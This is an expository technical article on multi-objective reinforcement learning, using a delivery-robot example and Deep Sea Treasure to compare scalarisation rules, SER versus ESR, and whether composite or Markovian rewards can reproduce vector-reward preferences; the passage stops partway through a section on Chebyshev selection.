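# Multi-objective reinforcement learning: combining several reward signals when the agent chooses an action

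## Vector rewards and how a choice is made from them

Multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) is a branch of machine learning in which agents with more than one objective learn by trial and error. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot or a control program. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives one number, the reward, after each action and learns to make the total reward as large as possible. In MORL, it receives a vector reward, with one number for each objective, and someone has to decide how the objectives trade off. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant, whose operators may want to produce energy, keep farmers supplied with water and lower the risk of a flood.

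Engineers commonly combine such goals into one number, called a composite reward, before learning starts: a large penalty for a flood, a bonus for power, and a penalty for each step on which the farmers are short of water. They train the agent, watch what it does, and adjust the penalties and bonus if they dislike the result. Alternatively, the agent can keep a separate estimate for each objective and combine the estimates only when it chooses an action. This approach is ordinary reinforcement learning with vectors in place of single numbers, so the single-number version is described first.

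### Learning from a single number

A hypothetical delivery robot, with invented numbers, can serve as an example. At any moment the robot is in a state, which covers everything relevant to what happens next: its location, its cargo and its battery charge. It takes an action, such as turning onto a road at a junction. It then enters a new state and receives a reward, such as 1 for each parcel delivered on the way.

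The standard model of sequential decision-making is the Markov decision process. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, define it by a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $R$, a probability distribution $\mu$ over starting states and a discount factor $\gamma$. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

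A reward covers one step, but the robot should care about the whole shift. The return is the sum of the rewards from time $t$ onwards, with later ones shrunk by the discount factor:

$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a delay of ten steps reduces a reward to about a third of its original size. Tasks that are sure to end don't need discounting, so $\gamma$ can be 1. A policy, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for acting, which gives an action, or a probability for each action, in each state. The value of a policy is its expected return, which is the average return over all possible random outcomes.

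The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. If the robot had a table of correct Q-values for the best policy, choosing would be trivial: look up the roads at this junction and take the one with the highest entry. Q-learning, an algorithm that Watkins devised, builds such a table from experience. After each step the agent corrects one entry:

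$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the state the agent has just reached, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. Suppose the entry for a road is 5. The robot takes the road, earns a reward of 1, and arrives at a junction whose best entry is 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the estimate from this trip is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and with $\alpha = 0.1$, the entry moves a tenth of the way there, to 5.5. Over many trips, these corrections make the entries for early decisions reflect the distant rewards those decisions lead to.

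The robot must also try roads that look worse, or it will never find out that it was wrong about them. Under a common rule called "ε-greedy", it takes a random action with a small probability ε and the best-looking action otherwise. Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé (2013) recall in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that the entries converge to the correct values if the agent keeps visiting every state and action and the learning rate changes suitably over time.

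### From numbers to vectors

A multi-objective Markov decision process differs from the ordinary kind in one item. The reward function now returns $d$ numbers, with $d \geq 2$:

$$\mathbf{R}: S \times A \times S \to \mathbb{R}^d$$

Suppose the robot has two objectives, parcels delivered and hours of battery charge left when the shift ends. A vector reward of (2, 0) during the shift means two parcels delivered and no battery reward yet. Rewards are added separately for each objective, so the return is also a vector. The value of a policy becomes a vector $\mathbf{V}^\pi$, and each table entry becomes a vector Q-value, which contains the expected return for each objective.

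With vector rewards, there may be no single best action. If one road gives (12, 0) and another gives (8, 3), the first is better for parcels and the second is better for charge. A policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one, so (8, 3) dominates (7, 3). A policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto-optimal, and all such policies together form the Pareto front. Dominance rules out the policies that are not on the front, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining ones to choose.

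To choose between vectors, the agent needs a scalarisation function, or utility function, $u: \mathbb{R}^d \to \mathbb{R}$, which turns a vector into one number. Roijers and colleagues require only that a policy's utility rise if the policy gains on some objective and loses on none. They find it hard to think of a function that violates this condition without a highly unnatural notion of reward. Two popular rules, discussed below, violate it slightly.

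### One step of multi-objective Q-learning

Q-learning becomes a multi-objective method when the agent stores vectors in its table and picks the best action by a rule that reflects the user's overall utility (Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, 2024, *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*). Van Moffaert and colleagues wrote the procedure as a general loop that can use any scalarisation function.

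The robot is at a junction with three roads. Its table holds these vector Q-values: ring road (12, 0), side streets (4, 5), high street (8, 3). Let $u$ be the plain average of the two components, and let $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$.

The robot reads the three vectors and applies $u$ to each, which gives 6, 4.5 and 5.5. The ring road scores highest, so the robot takes it, unless this happens to be one of its random explorations. On the way it delivers two parcels and receives the vector reward (2, 0). It arrives at another junction, where two roads have the entries (9, 1) and (5, 4). Their utilities are 5 and 4.5, so the road with (9, 1) counts as the best next action $a^*$. Now the robot corrects the ring road's entry, one objective at a time:

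$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(s',a^*) - Q_i(s,a)\,\big]$$

For parcels this gives 12 + 0.1 × (2 + 9 − 12) = 11.9, and for charge 0 + 0.1 × (0 + 1 − 0) = 0.1. The entry moves from (12, 0) to (11.9, 0.1).

Both components use the same next action $a^*$, the one that $u$ ranks highest. If each objective ran its own Q-learning, with its own maximum, the parcels component would look ahead to the road with 9 parcels and the charge component to the road with 4 hours. The robot would then expect (9, 4) from the second junction, but no road there leads to it. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) warn against such fully independent updates for a similar reason, since the resulting actions are suboptimal for some of the objectives.

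The robot uses the utility function to choose its next action, but the table still stores parcels and hours, not utilities. With a weighted average like this one, the robot can choose using only the environment's state. If $u$ is non-linear, it generally needs an augmented state, which also includes the rewards accumulated so far and, with discounting, the time step.

### Four rules, one table

We can see how much depends on $u$ by returning the robot to the first junction, with the entries restored to their values before the update, and applying four of the most common rules in the literature.

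Linear scalarisation is the weighted sum:

$$u(\mathbf{v}) = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

The weights are positive and add up to 1. They act like prices, and the rule works well when real prices exist. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine that yields several minerals, where multiplying the kilos of each by its price and adding the results gives the value of everything dug out. Of the four rules, this is also the only one that a designer can move into a composite reward without changing which policy is best. Weights are harder to choose when there are no market prices. With equal weights, the ring road is the robot's best route. With weights of 0.4 for parcels and 0.6 for charge, the high street comes first with a score of 5.0, ahead of the ring road at 4.8 and the side streets at 4.6.

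Chebyshev scalarisation starts from an ideal point $\mathbf{z}^*$, a vector with the best value of every objective at once, which usually no action attains. It scores each action by its largest weighted shortfall from that point:

$$\max_i \, w_i\,|v_i - z_i^*|$$

The agent chooses the action with the smallest score, so an action that does very badly on any objective is unlikely to be chosen. In the version by Van Moffaert and colleagues, the ideal point is updated during training to the best value recorded so far for each objective, plus a small constant. Because only the largest shortfall counts, the rule can miss improvements on other objectives. If the high street offered (8, 4) instead of (8, 3), its largest shortfall would still be the four missing parcels, so its score would not change. The survey by Roijers and colleagues fixes this by adding a tiny multiple of the sum of all the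 weighted shortfalls. It also negates the whole score, so that higher is better.

Thresholded lexicographic ordering (TLO) ranks the objectives by importance and gives each one except the last a threshold. To compare two vectors, the agent clips each value at its threshold, so that any value above the threshold counts as equal to it. It starts with the most important objective and moves to the next only if the clipped values tie. If all the earlier objectives tie, the agent prefers the vector with the larger value on the last one. For two objectives in order of importance, the agent compares $\min(v_1, \tau_1)$ first and $v_2$ only to break a tie.

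The idea goes back to *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari, 1998), which introduced it with the example of Leibniz's ass. The donkey stands midway between two plates of food. If it walks to one, a thief may take the other, and because it can't bear to lose either, it stays where it is and starves. The paper's compromise is to give no reward for food beyond what the donkey needs to survive and to choose, among the policies that keep it alive, the one that loses the fewest plates.

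TLO is an ordering, not a function that yields a score. *gTLO* (2022), which extends the method to deep learning, describes it as a non-linear mechanism for selecting actions, used in place of a scalarisation function. Vamplew and colleagues note that some lexicographic preferences may be impossible to represent with a single number. The lack of a score hardly matters in practice, because the agent only needs to know which action ranks first.

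Maximin looks at the worst objective alone:

$$u(\mathbf{v}) = \min_i v_i$$

The max-min rule chooses the vector whose smallest component is largest. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses this rule to treat the objectives fairly. Under the widely used weighted sum, by contrast, a large gain on one objective can make up for neglect of another. Like plain Chebyshev scalarisation, the max-min rule ignores some improvements in one objective that don't worsen any other. For example, it gives (4, 5) and (4, 9) the same score.

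In the robot example, linear and Chebyshev scalarisation both give each objective a weight of 0.5, and the ideal point is (12, 5). TLO puts the battery first, with a threshold of 3 hours, and parcels second.

| Road | Vector Q-value (parcels, hours) | Linear: highest wins | Chebyshev: lowest wins | TLO: clipped hours, then parcels | Maximin: highest wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road | (12, 0) | 6.0 (1st) | 2.5 (2nd) | 0, then 12 (3rd) | 0 (3rd) |
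| Side streets | (4, 5) | 4.5 (3rd) | 4.0 (3rd) | 3, then 4 (2nd) | 4 (1st) |
| High street | (8, 3) | 5.5 (2nd) | 2.0 (1st) | 3, then 8 (1st) | 3 (2nd) |

The four rules produce four different orders, and each road wins at least once. No road dominates another, so each choice is Pareto optimal. Chebyshev scalarisation and TLO both select the high street, but for different reasons. Under Chebyshev scalarisation it wins because it is not very far from the ideal on any objective, and under TLO because it has the most parcels among the roads that leave 3 hours of charge. TLO puts the ring road last because it empties the battery, while Chebyshev scalarisation puts the side streets last because losing eight parcels there is worse by its measure than losing five hours of charge on the ring road.

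Hours and parcels are different kinds of quantity, but three of the rules treat them as the same kind. If the charge is measured in minutes, the vectors become (12, 0), (4, 300) and (8, 180). The roads are unchanged, but maximin now puts the high street first, and linear and Chebyshev scalarisation with equal weights both switch to the side streets. A designer can correct the weighted rules by dividing the weight on charge by sixty. Maximin has no weights, so its choice depends on the scale of the rewards themselves. TLO gives the same answer as before once the threshold is converted to 180 minutes. This is much of its appeal for Tercan and Prabhu, who observe that objectives usually come in incomparable quantities, such as money, time and carbon emissions, and that people find it easier to say what is good enough than to set an exchange rate between them.

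TLO's drawback is its abrupt cutoff. A road that left 2.9 hours of charge and delivered a hundred parcels would lose to the side streets, which deliver four parcels. Some researchers soften the rule by replacing the fixed threshold with a slack, an allowance measured from the best achievable value. In Tercan and Prabhu's illustration, a threshold means "I need to get there in 30 minutes" and a slack means taking at most 20% longer than the fastest possible time. Thresholds and slacks need different algorithms.

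### The average outcome or each single outcome

When chance affects the outcome, there is one more decision to make: whether to apply $u$ before or after taking the average. The scalarised expected return (SER) averages the return vectors first and then applies $u$:

$$\text{SER} = u\Big(\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \mathbf{r}_{k+1} \,\Big|\, \pi\Big]\Big)$$

The expected scalarised return (ESR) applies $u$ to the outcome of each episode, meaning one complete run of the task, and then averages the utilities:

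$$\text{ESR} = \mathbb{E}\Big[u\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \mathbf{r}_{k+1}\Big) \,\Big|\, \pi\Big]$$

Vamplew and colleagues illustrate SER with a logistics company that wants quick deliveries and low fuel consumption. The company makes many deliveries, so it cares about its average delivery time and fuel use. They illustrate ESR with a patient whose treatment involves a trade-off between effectiveness and side effects. The patient goes through the treatment once, so a good average over all patients doesn't help if that patient's own result is bad.

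SER and ESR can rank the same two options differently. Suppose each objective is scored from 0 to 10 and $u$ is maximin, so it returns the lower of the two scores. Option X yields (10, 0) half the time and (0, 10) the other half, while option Y always yields (4, 4). The average vector of X is (5, 5), so its SER is 5, against 4 for Y. SER suits the company, because with half its vans fast but heavy on fuel and half slow but economical, it does better over a year than with Y on both objectives. But every single outcome of X contains a zero, so its ESR is 0, against 4 for Y. ESR suits a patient, because X would give them either a cure with the worst side effects or no cure and no side effects.

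SER and ESR coincide if $u$ is linear, or if the environment and the policy are both deterministic. Otherwise the choice depends on whether people care about the average result over many runs or the result of each run, and the same task can call for either. Hayes and colleagues describe a commuter with a flexible employer, for whom early days make up for late ones, which calls for SER. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey matters separately, which calls for ESR. In 2021 they found that SER was more common in multi-objective work and that ESR was badly understudied in reinforcement learning. A vector Q-value is an average, so an agent that applies $u$ to its Q-table makes an SER-style calculation by default.

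### Where the goals can come together

The robot learned vectors and combined its goals when it chose an action, applying $u$ each time it reached a junction. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) describes $u$ in this role as a way to order the Q-values available at each state.

A designer can also combine the objectives earlier, in the reward. The agent then learns from a single composite reward and does not receive a separate reward for each objective.

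The rewards can also be combined after learning. In that case, the algorithm learns a set of policies with different trade-offs, and a person or a formula picks one. In Ding and colleagues' example of planning a trip, a traveller with a fixed budget or deadline needs only one policy, while one who has not decided how to balance time against money needs the full range. Roijers and colleagues imagine a public transport system whose planners must weigh passengers' time against pollution credits, which change in price daily. The planners could compute the policies in advance and choose one each day based on the current price.

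There are two main ways to obtain such a set. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) distinguishes "outer-loop" methods, which run a single-policy algorithm repeatedly with different settings, from "inner-loop" methods, which learn many policies in one run. In its outer-loop experiments, a task with two objectives needed 11 separate training runs because the weights varied in steps of 0.1. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) extends fairness methods that learn one policy for a fixed preference, so that they learn a set of fair policies for users with different preferences.

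## How this differs from training on one composite reward

An agent with vector Q-values usually still ranks its actions by a single number, their utility. In a 2021 comment on *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, an essay by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asked whether such an agent does anything new. He wrote that if $V$ is the vector of values and $S$ is the scalarisation function, one could call the method ordinary single-objective learning with the objective $S(V)$.

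Smith answered that in his group's work the agent combines its objectives when it selects an action, not when it receives rewards and learns from them. He thought the name was a matter of semantics, but he would have accepted Byrnes's description for an agent that combines its objectives in the reward. Pihlakas added that a designer can apply a non-linear transformation to either the rewards or the Q-values, and that the choice changes how the agent behaves.

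One way to test whether the two methods differ is to look for a composite reward from which an ordinary agent would learn the same behaviour. Whether one exists depends on the utility function, the choice between SER and ESR, and what the agent can remember.

### Weighted sums: the two methods agree

Take any policy $\pi$ and any weights $w_i$. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so the weights can move inside:

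$$\sum_i w_i\, Q_i^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{i,k+1}\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \sum_i w_i\, r_{i,k+1}\Big]$$

For every policy, the weighted sum of the components of its vector Q-value equals its ordinary Q-value when each reward is the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i r_i$. The same policy is therefore best under both measures.

They also match at every step of learning, provided the two agents start from matching tables, have the same experiences and break ties the same way. In the delivery robot's update, the entry for the ring road moved from (12, 0) to (11.9, 0.1), so its average stayed at 6. A robot trained on the average of the two rewards would have a 6 in that entry. It would receive a reward of 1 for the two parcels and find a best next entry of 5, so its new estimate would be 1 + 5 = 6 and its entry would also stay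 at 6.

For linear $u$, Byrnes's description is correct about behaviour, but the vector agent has a record of parcels and hours that the other agent lacks. Byrnes was attracted to the method because a person can inspect the vector and change the scalarisation function while the agent is running. He thought that no single objective function, however complicated, could offer either.

### ESR: pay the agent for each change in utility

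Now let $u$ be non-linear, and suppose that the result of each episode matters separately. Let $\mathbf{P}_t$ be the total of the discounted rewards that the agent has received by time $t$, so that $\mathbf{P}_{t+1} = \mathbf{P}_t + \gamma^t \mathbf{r}_{t+1}$. After each action, pay the agent the change in the utility of this total:

$$\tilde r_{t+1} = u(\mathbf{P}_{t+1}) - u(\mathbf{P}_t)$$

When these payments are added up over an episode of $T$ steps, each intermediate utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Everything cancels except the two ends:

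$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \tilde r_{t+1} = u(\mathbf{P}_T) - u(\mathbf{0})$$

The term $u(\mathbf{0})$ is the same for every policy, so an agent that maximises the expected sum of these rewards also maximises the expected utility of an episode, which is the ESR.

Suppose a robot delivers parcels and letters, its utility function is maximin, and there is no discounting:

| Step | Vector reward (parcels, letters) | Total so far | Utility of the total | Composite reward |
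|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 3) | (2, 3) | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | (3, 0) | (5, 3) | 3 | 1 |

The composite rewards add up to 3, the utility of the final total. The robot gets a reward of 0 for two parcels at the start but 1 for three parcels at the end, because by then it has letters to balance them. The value of a delivery depends on earlier deliveries, so the ordinary agent needs the augmented state. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) illustrates this with a small task in which the best action in one state depends on the reward received before reaching it.

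Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use this construction and prove that it yields the best policy for the given utility function. Their composite reward has an extra factor:

$$\gamma^{-t}\,\big[u(\mathbf{P}_{t+1}) - u(\mathbf{P}_t)\big]$$

A standard learning algorithm multiplies the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. The factor $\gamma^{-t}$ cancels this second discounting, so designers can use common algorithms without modification. If $u$ is linear, the expression reduces to the weighted sum of the current rewards, and the agent no longer needs the running total. The paper's method generates a varied set of non-linear utility functions and trains one policy for each, so a system built for multi-objective problems trains all its policies on composite rewards.

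*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general form of the same idea. The reward hypothesis is the claim that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. The paper defines the reward for a step as the change in utility when that step is added to the history. In general, computing this reward requires remembering the whole history. Here the running total is enough, together with the time step if there is discounting, because $u$ depends on nothing else.

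Bowling and colleagues also give a condition under which a reward can depend on the latest step alone. When the same step is added to the start of two histories, the difference between their utilities may only shrink by a discount factor. Maximin violates this condition. Three parcels alone and three letters alone both have a utility of 0. Adding two parcels to the start of each changes the first history to (5, 0), which still has a utility of 0, and the second to (2, 3), which has a utility of 2. The difference grows from 0 to 2, which can't result from multiplying it by a discount factor.

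So an ordinary agent with a suitable memory can do everything that ESR requires. It may do better than an agent with a vector Q-table, since the table stores average returns and ESR requires average utility. The formula is also useful in practice because the designer doesn't have to invent the composite reward by hand. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, cite an analysis by Knox and colleagues of published reward functions for self-driving cars. Under even the most risk-averse of these functions, a policy would count as acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as the analysts' estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

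### Transforming rewards or transforming Q-values

A designer might try something simpler and apply the non-linear function to each reward separately. This gives the agent a different goal. Take one objective, no discounting, and the function

$$f(x) = 1 - e^{-x}$$

which magnifies losses and flattens gains. An action brings a reward of −2 and then, one step later, a reward of +2. The Q-value of the action is 0, and $f(0) = 0$, so an agent that transforms Q-values is indifferent between this action and one that changes nothing. If the designer transforms each reward first, the loss becomes $f(-2) \approx -6.39$ and the gain becomes $f(2) \approx 0.86$. The total is about −5.5, and the agent avoids the action.

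Rewarding the agent for changes in utility gives −6.39 for the first step and +6.39 for the second, because the second step brings the total back to zero. These rewards sum to 0, matching the transformed return.

Pihlakas described transforming rewards as more risk-averse and as "fair" towards individual time steps, because it applies the function before a later gain can average out an earlier loss. He also reported that it slows learning. Which behaviour is preferable depends on what the reward represents. A later gain repairs a loss of 2 if the loss is a temporary dip in a bank balance, but a double ration is poor compensation for a day without food. Smith and colleagues listed the choice as an open question.

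Transforming rewards also makes the result depend on how finely the designer divides time. A loss of 2 in one step becomes a penalty of 6.39, but two successive losses of 1 become penalties that total only 3.44. Transforming the return avoids this, since both sequences add up to −2.

The methods also differ when outcomes are random. Suppose an action leads to −2 or +2 with equal probability. Its Q-value is again 0, so an agent that transforms Q-values ignores the risk. The average of the transformed outcomes is about −2.8, so an agent trained on transformed rewards avoids the action. Transforming Q-values does guard against imbalance between objectives. If an action's vector Q-value is (−2, 2) and the agent adds up the transformed components, the result is −5.5, so a gain on one objective doesn't make up for an equal loss on the other.

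### SER: no composite reward is enough

SER applies $u$ to the average return over many episodes. The rewards for changes in utility cannot reproduce this, because each one depends on a single episode. A single-step task shows that no other composite reward can reproduce it either.

The robot chooses between two roads. Road A yields four parcels, (4, 0), and road B yields four letters, (0, 4). The utility function is maximin. If the robot takes road A with probability $p$, its average return is $(4p,\ 4(1-p))$, and its SER is

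$$\min\big(4p,\ 4(1-p)\big)$$

This is 0 if the robot always takes road A or always takes road B, and 2 if it picks between them by tossing a fair coin.

If any composite reward replaces the vectors, with expected value $a$ on road A and $b$ on road B, the robot's expected reward is $pa + (1-p)b$. This lies between $a$ and $b$, so the coin toss can never earn more than the better road. If $a = b$, every policy earns the same, although their SERs range from 0 to 2. An augmented state doesn't help, because the task ends after one action and there is nothing to remember.

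Maximin under SER violates the independence axiom, an assumption behind expected utility. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the axiom means that someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate. Roads A and B are equally bad, so by the axiom a coin toss between them should be exactly as bad as taking road B for certain, but under maximin it is better by 2.

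Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that, for agents that keep a running total of their past rewards, if an objective is not an expected utility, no choice of reward can turn it into ordinary reinforcement learning. SER with a non-linear $u$ is generally not an expected utility. For discounted tasks, the theorem also requires the objective to be indifferent to the discount factor. Their agents track a rescaled total but not the time step, whereas Cai and colleagues include the time in the state.

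A vector Q-table does not by itself solve this problem with composite rewards. An agent that applies maximin to (4, 0) and (0, 4) gets 0 both times, so it ranks the two roads equally. If it breaks ties at random, it happens to produce the even mixture. But if road A returns (4, 1) instead, the agent takes road A every time, for a utility of 1. Taking road A with probability 4/7 and road B otherwise would average about 2.29 parcels and 2.29 letters, for a utility of 2.29. Greedy selection misses this better policy because it compares only single actions, not mixtures of them.

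Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, suggest a way around this for utility functions with a gradient, such as a soft version of maximin. The algorithm would estimate the policy's average return on each objective, compute how the utility of those averages changes with the policy's parameters, and adjust the parameters to increase that utility. It can arrive at a mixture because it changes probabilities.

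### What a reward can express without memory

Most reinforcement learning uses Markovian rewards, which depend only on the current step. Skalse and Abate prove that one such reward can replace a vector reward only if the multi-objective rule amounts to a weighted sum of the objectives. The single reward must rank all policies in the same order as the rule does, while the states, actions, transitions and discount factor stay the same.

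They compare the result to John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem in welfare economics. If a group and its members all rank uncertain outcomes by expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

Maximin therefore has no equivalent Markovian reward, except in degenerate cases, such as a task where the same objective is lowest under every policy and the others never matter. A rule that maximises one objective once another has reached a threshold has no equivalent either, unless every policy reaches the threshold or none does.

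Under a second theorem, if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markovian rewards rank all conceivable episodes in the same order, the return from one is a rescaled and shifted version of the return from the other. So a designer who wants the agent to maximise, say, the logarithm of its return cannot achieve this with a Markovian reward. Cai and colleagues can achieve it because they change the state. Skalse and Abate mention an exception where the state doesn't need to change. In a tree-shaped environment, only one route leads to each state, so all the earlier rewards can be worked out from the state. But the designer would need to know the environment in detail, and the reward would no longer produce the same behaviour in other environments.

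Requiring a reward to rank all policies correctly is a strict test. Skalse and Abate show that for any single deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some Markovian reward makes it optimal. A designer who knew the best policy of this kind could therefore always write a reward for it. Skalse and Abate defend the strict test by arguing that training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank the inferior policies correctly. In the two-road task, a single reward fails even if only the best policy has to be ranked correctly, because that policy is a coin toss between the roads and no reward can make the coin toss better than both roads.

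Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, reach a related conclusion without starting from several objectives. They consider a person who must convey a task to a learning agent through a reward. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of episodes. For each type, they prove that there are tasks no Markovian reward can express.

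One example is the instruction "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Going north everywhere is acceptable, and so is going east everywhere, but a policy that mixes the two is not. If the state is only the agent's position, no reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others. A smaller example has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one state. If both acceptable policies are optimal, both actions must be optimal in both states, so the two forbidden policies, which repeat the same action, are also optimal.

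To see how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each experimental setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. These results assume deterministic policies and a reward that cannot depend on history. They don't show that a vector reward would succeed where a single one fails. In the grid example, a single reward would work if the state included the previous move and the agent were rewarded for repeating it.

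### Lexicographic rules

In the 2021 exchange, Pihlakas described lexicographic ordering as a third approach and called it "truly multi-objective", because the agent compares vectors without merging them. He thought it would be unwieldy with many objectives, and suggested two groups of objectives, one for alignment and one for performance, with a strict order between the groups and smooth trade-offs inside each.

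Under a pure lexicographic rule, which has no thresholds, the smallest gain on the first objective outweighs any gain on the second. Suppose an agent must choose between a certain (0, 5) and a gamble that gives (1, 0) with probability $p$ and (0, 0) otherwise. It prefers the gamble for any $p > 0$, because the gamble has the higher average on the first objective, but prefers (0, 5) at $p = 0$. No value of $p$ makes the two options equally good, although expected utility requires one. A composite reward with a very large weight on the first objective can reproduce the rule's choices when the agent compares only a few outcomes with clear gaps between them. If policies can differ by arbitrarily small amounts on the first objective, every finite weight ranks some policies differently from the rule.

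TLO fails in the same way as maximin. With its threshold of 3 hours, the delivery robot preferred the high street (8, 3) to the side streets (4, 5). Suppose that on half of all days roadworks force it onto the ring road (12, 0), whatever it would have chosen. The averages are then 10 parcels and 1.5 hours with the high street, and 8 parcels and 2.5 hours with the side streets. Neither reaches the threshold, so the robot prefers the side streets, which come closer. The roadworks affect both options equally but reverse the preference, which cannot happen when an agent maximises the expected value of a single reward.

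### The utility function also shapes what the agent learns

Smith's reply to Byrnes needs qualifying because, although Smith's agents combine their objectives at action selection, the selected action also affects learning in Q-learning. Each update uses the next action that the utility function $u$ ranks highest, so a different $u$ can produce different Q-values. In the algorithm by Vamplew and colleagues, the agent adds the rewards received so far to the discounted Q-values before it ranks the next actions.

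The robot's second junction offered roads with (9, 1) and (5, 4) in parcels and hours. With the plain average as $u$, the first road ranks higher, so the entry for the ring road, which brings two parcels on the way, approaches (11, 1) over many trips. With maximin, the robot compares (11, 1) with (7, 4) and prefers the second, so the entry approaches (7, 4). Both entries are correct, because each describes what the ring road leads to if the robot keeps choosing by the rule it was trained with.

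A change of weights has the same effect. With 0.4 on parcels and 0.6 on hours, the road with (5, 4) scores 4.4 and the one with (9, 1) scores 4.2, so the entry again approaches (7, 4). The equality for weighted sums holds for a fixed policy. Applying new weights to an old table gives the old policy's value under those weights, which may be lower than the best policy's. If someone switches a trained robot from the average to maximin, its old table gives the ring road a score of 1, although a robot that also used maximin at the second junction could get 4 from that road.

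## Deep Sea Treasure: trade-offs that no weighted sum selects

For the delivery robot, a designer could make any of the three roads score highest by choosing suitable weights. In other tasks, some Pareto-optimal policies never score highest, whatever the weights. The standard example is Deep Sea Treasure, a small grid world that researchers have used to test MORL methods for more than a decade.

A submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid with 10 columns and 11 rows. At each step it moves one cell up, down, left or right. Each column has one treasure on the seabed, and the episode ends when the submarine reaches one. The treasures are worth 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 16, 24, 50, 74 and 124. The first component of the vector reward is the value of the treasure, which is 0 until the last step, and the second is −1 for every step. Without discounting, the nearest treasure gives a return of (1, −1)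 and the largest gives (124, −19). The quickest route to each treasure is Pareto-optimal, because every larger treasure takes longer to reach.

In *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure Problem*, Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2021) describe the original task as quite basic and not always representative of practical problems. It is still useful for comparing rules because all the correct answers are known in advance.

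### Why no weights select the treasure worth 50

The treasure worth 50 takes 14 steps to reach. Each policy is a point on a chart with treasure on one axis and time on the other.

1. Fix the weights and draw a line through all the points that would have the same score. The lines for other scores run parallel to it. Maximising the weighted sum means sliding the line towards more treasure and less time until only the last policy still touches it.
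2. Now join (1, −1) and (124, −19) with a straight segment. Its midpoint is (62.5, −10), which has more treasure than (50, −14) and takes less time. The midpoint therefore has a higher score than (50, −14) under any positive weights.
3. The midpoint's score is the average of the scores at the two ends, so at least one end scores as high as the midpoint or higher. That end beats (50, −14). This is true for all positive weights, so the sliding line never touches (50, −14) last.

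The other seven intermediate treasures also lie below the segment. The front is concave (it sags inwards between its ends), so a weighted sum can select only the ends. If the weight on treasure is below about 0.128, the sum selects the nearest treasure, and above that it selects the largest. A small change to the weight therefore either has no effect or changes the trip from 1 step to 19.

DST-Mixed, a later version, has a front that bulges outwards in some places and sags in others. It has ten Pareto-optimal deterministic policies, and Vamplew and colleagues report that only four of them are optimal under some choice of weights.

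Whether this matters depends on what the user wants. The midpoint (62.5, −10) is the average result of tossing a coin to choose between the nearest treasure and the largest. A user who cares only about averages over many trips, and doesn't mind randomness, should prefer the coin toss to the treasure worth 50. But if the submarine carried only enough air for 14 steps, it would run out on half of the coin-toss trips, and the treasure worth 50 would be the best one it could reach.

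The limit applies to weighted sums, but not to every composite reward. An ordinary agent with the augmented state could still reach the treasure worth 50 if it were rewarded for changes in a suitable non-linear utility.

### How Chebyshev selection and TLO reach the other treasures

A designer can make Chebyshev scalarisation select a particular Pareto-optimal policy by choosing weights that make the policy's weighted shortfalls from the ideal point equal across objectives. Only the largest weighted shortfall counts, so any policy with a better score would have to be closer to the ideal on every objective and would therefore dominate the chosen one. No policy dominates a Pareto-optimal one, so no policy can score better than the chosen one, whatever the shape of the front.

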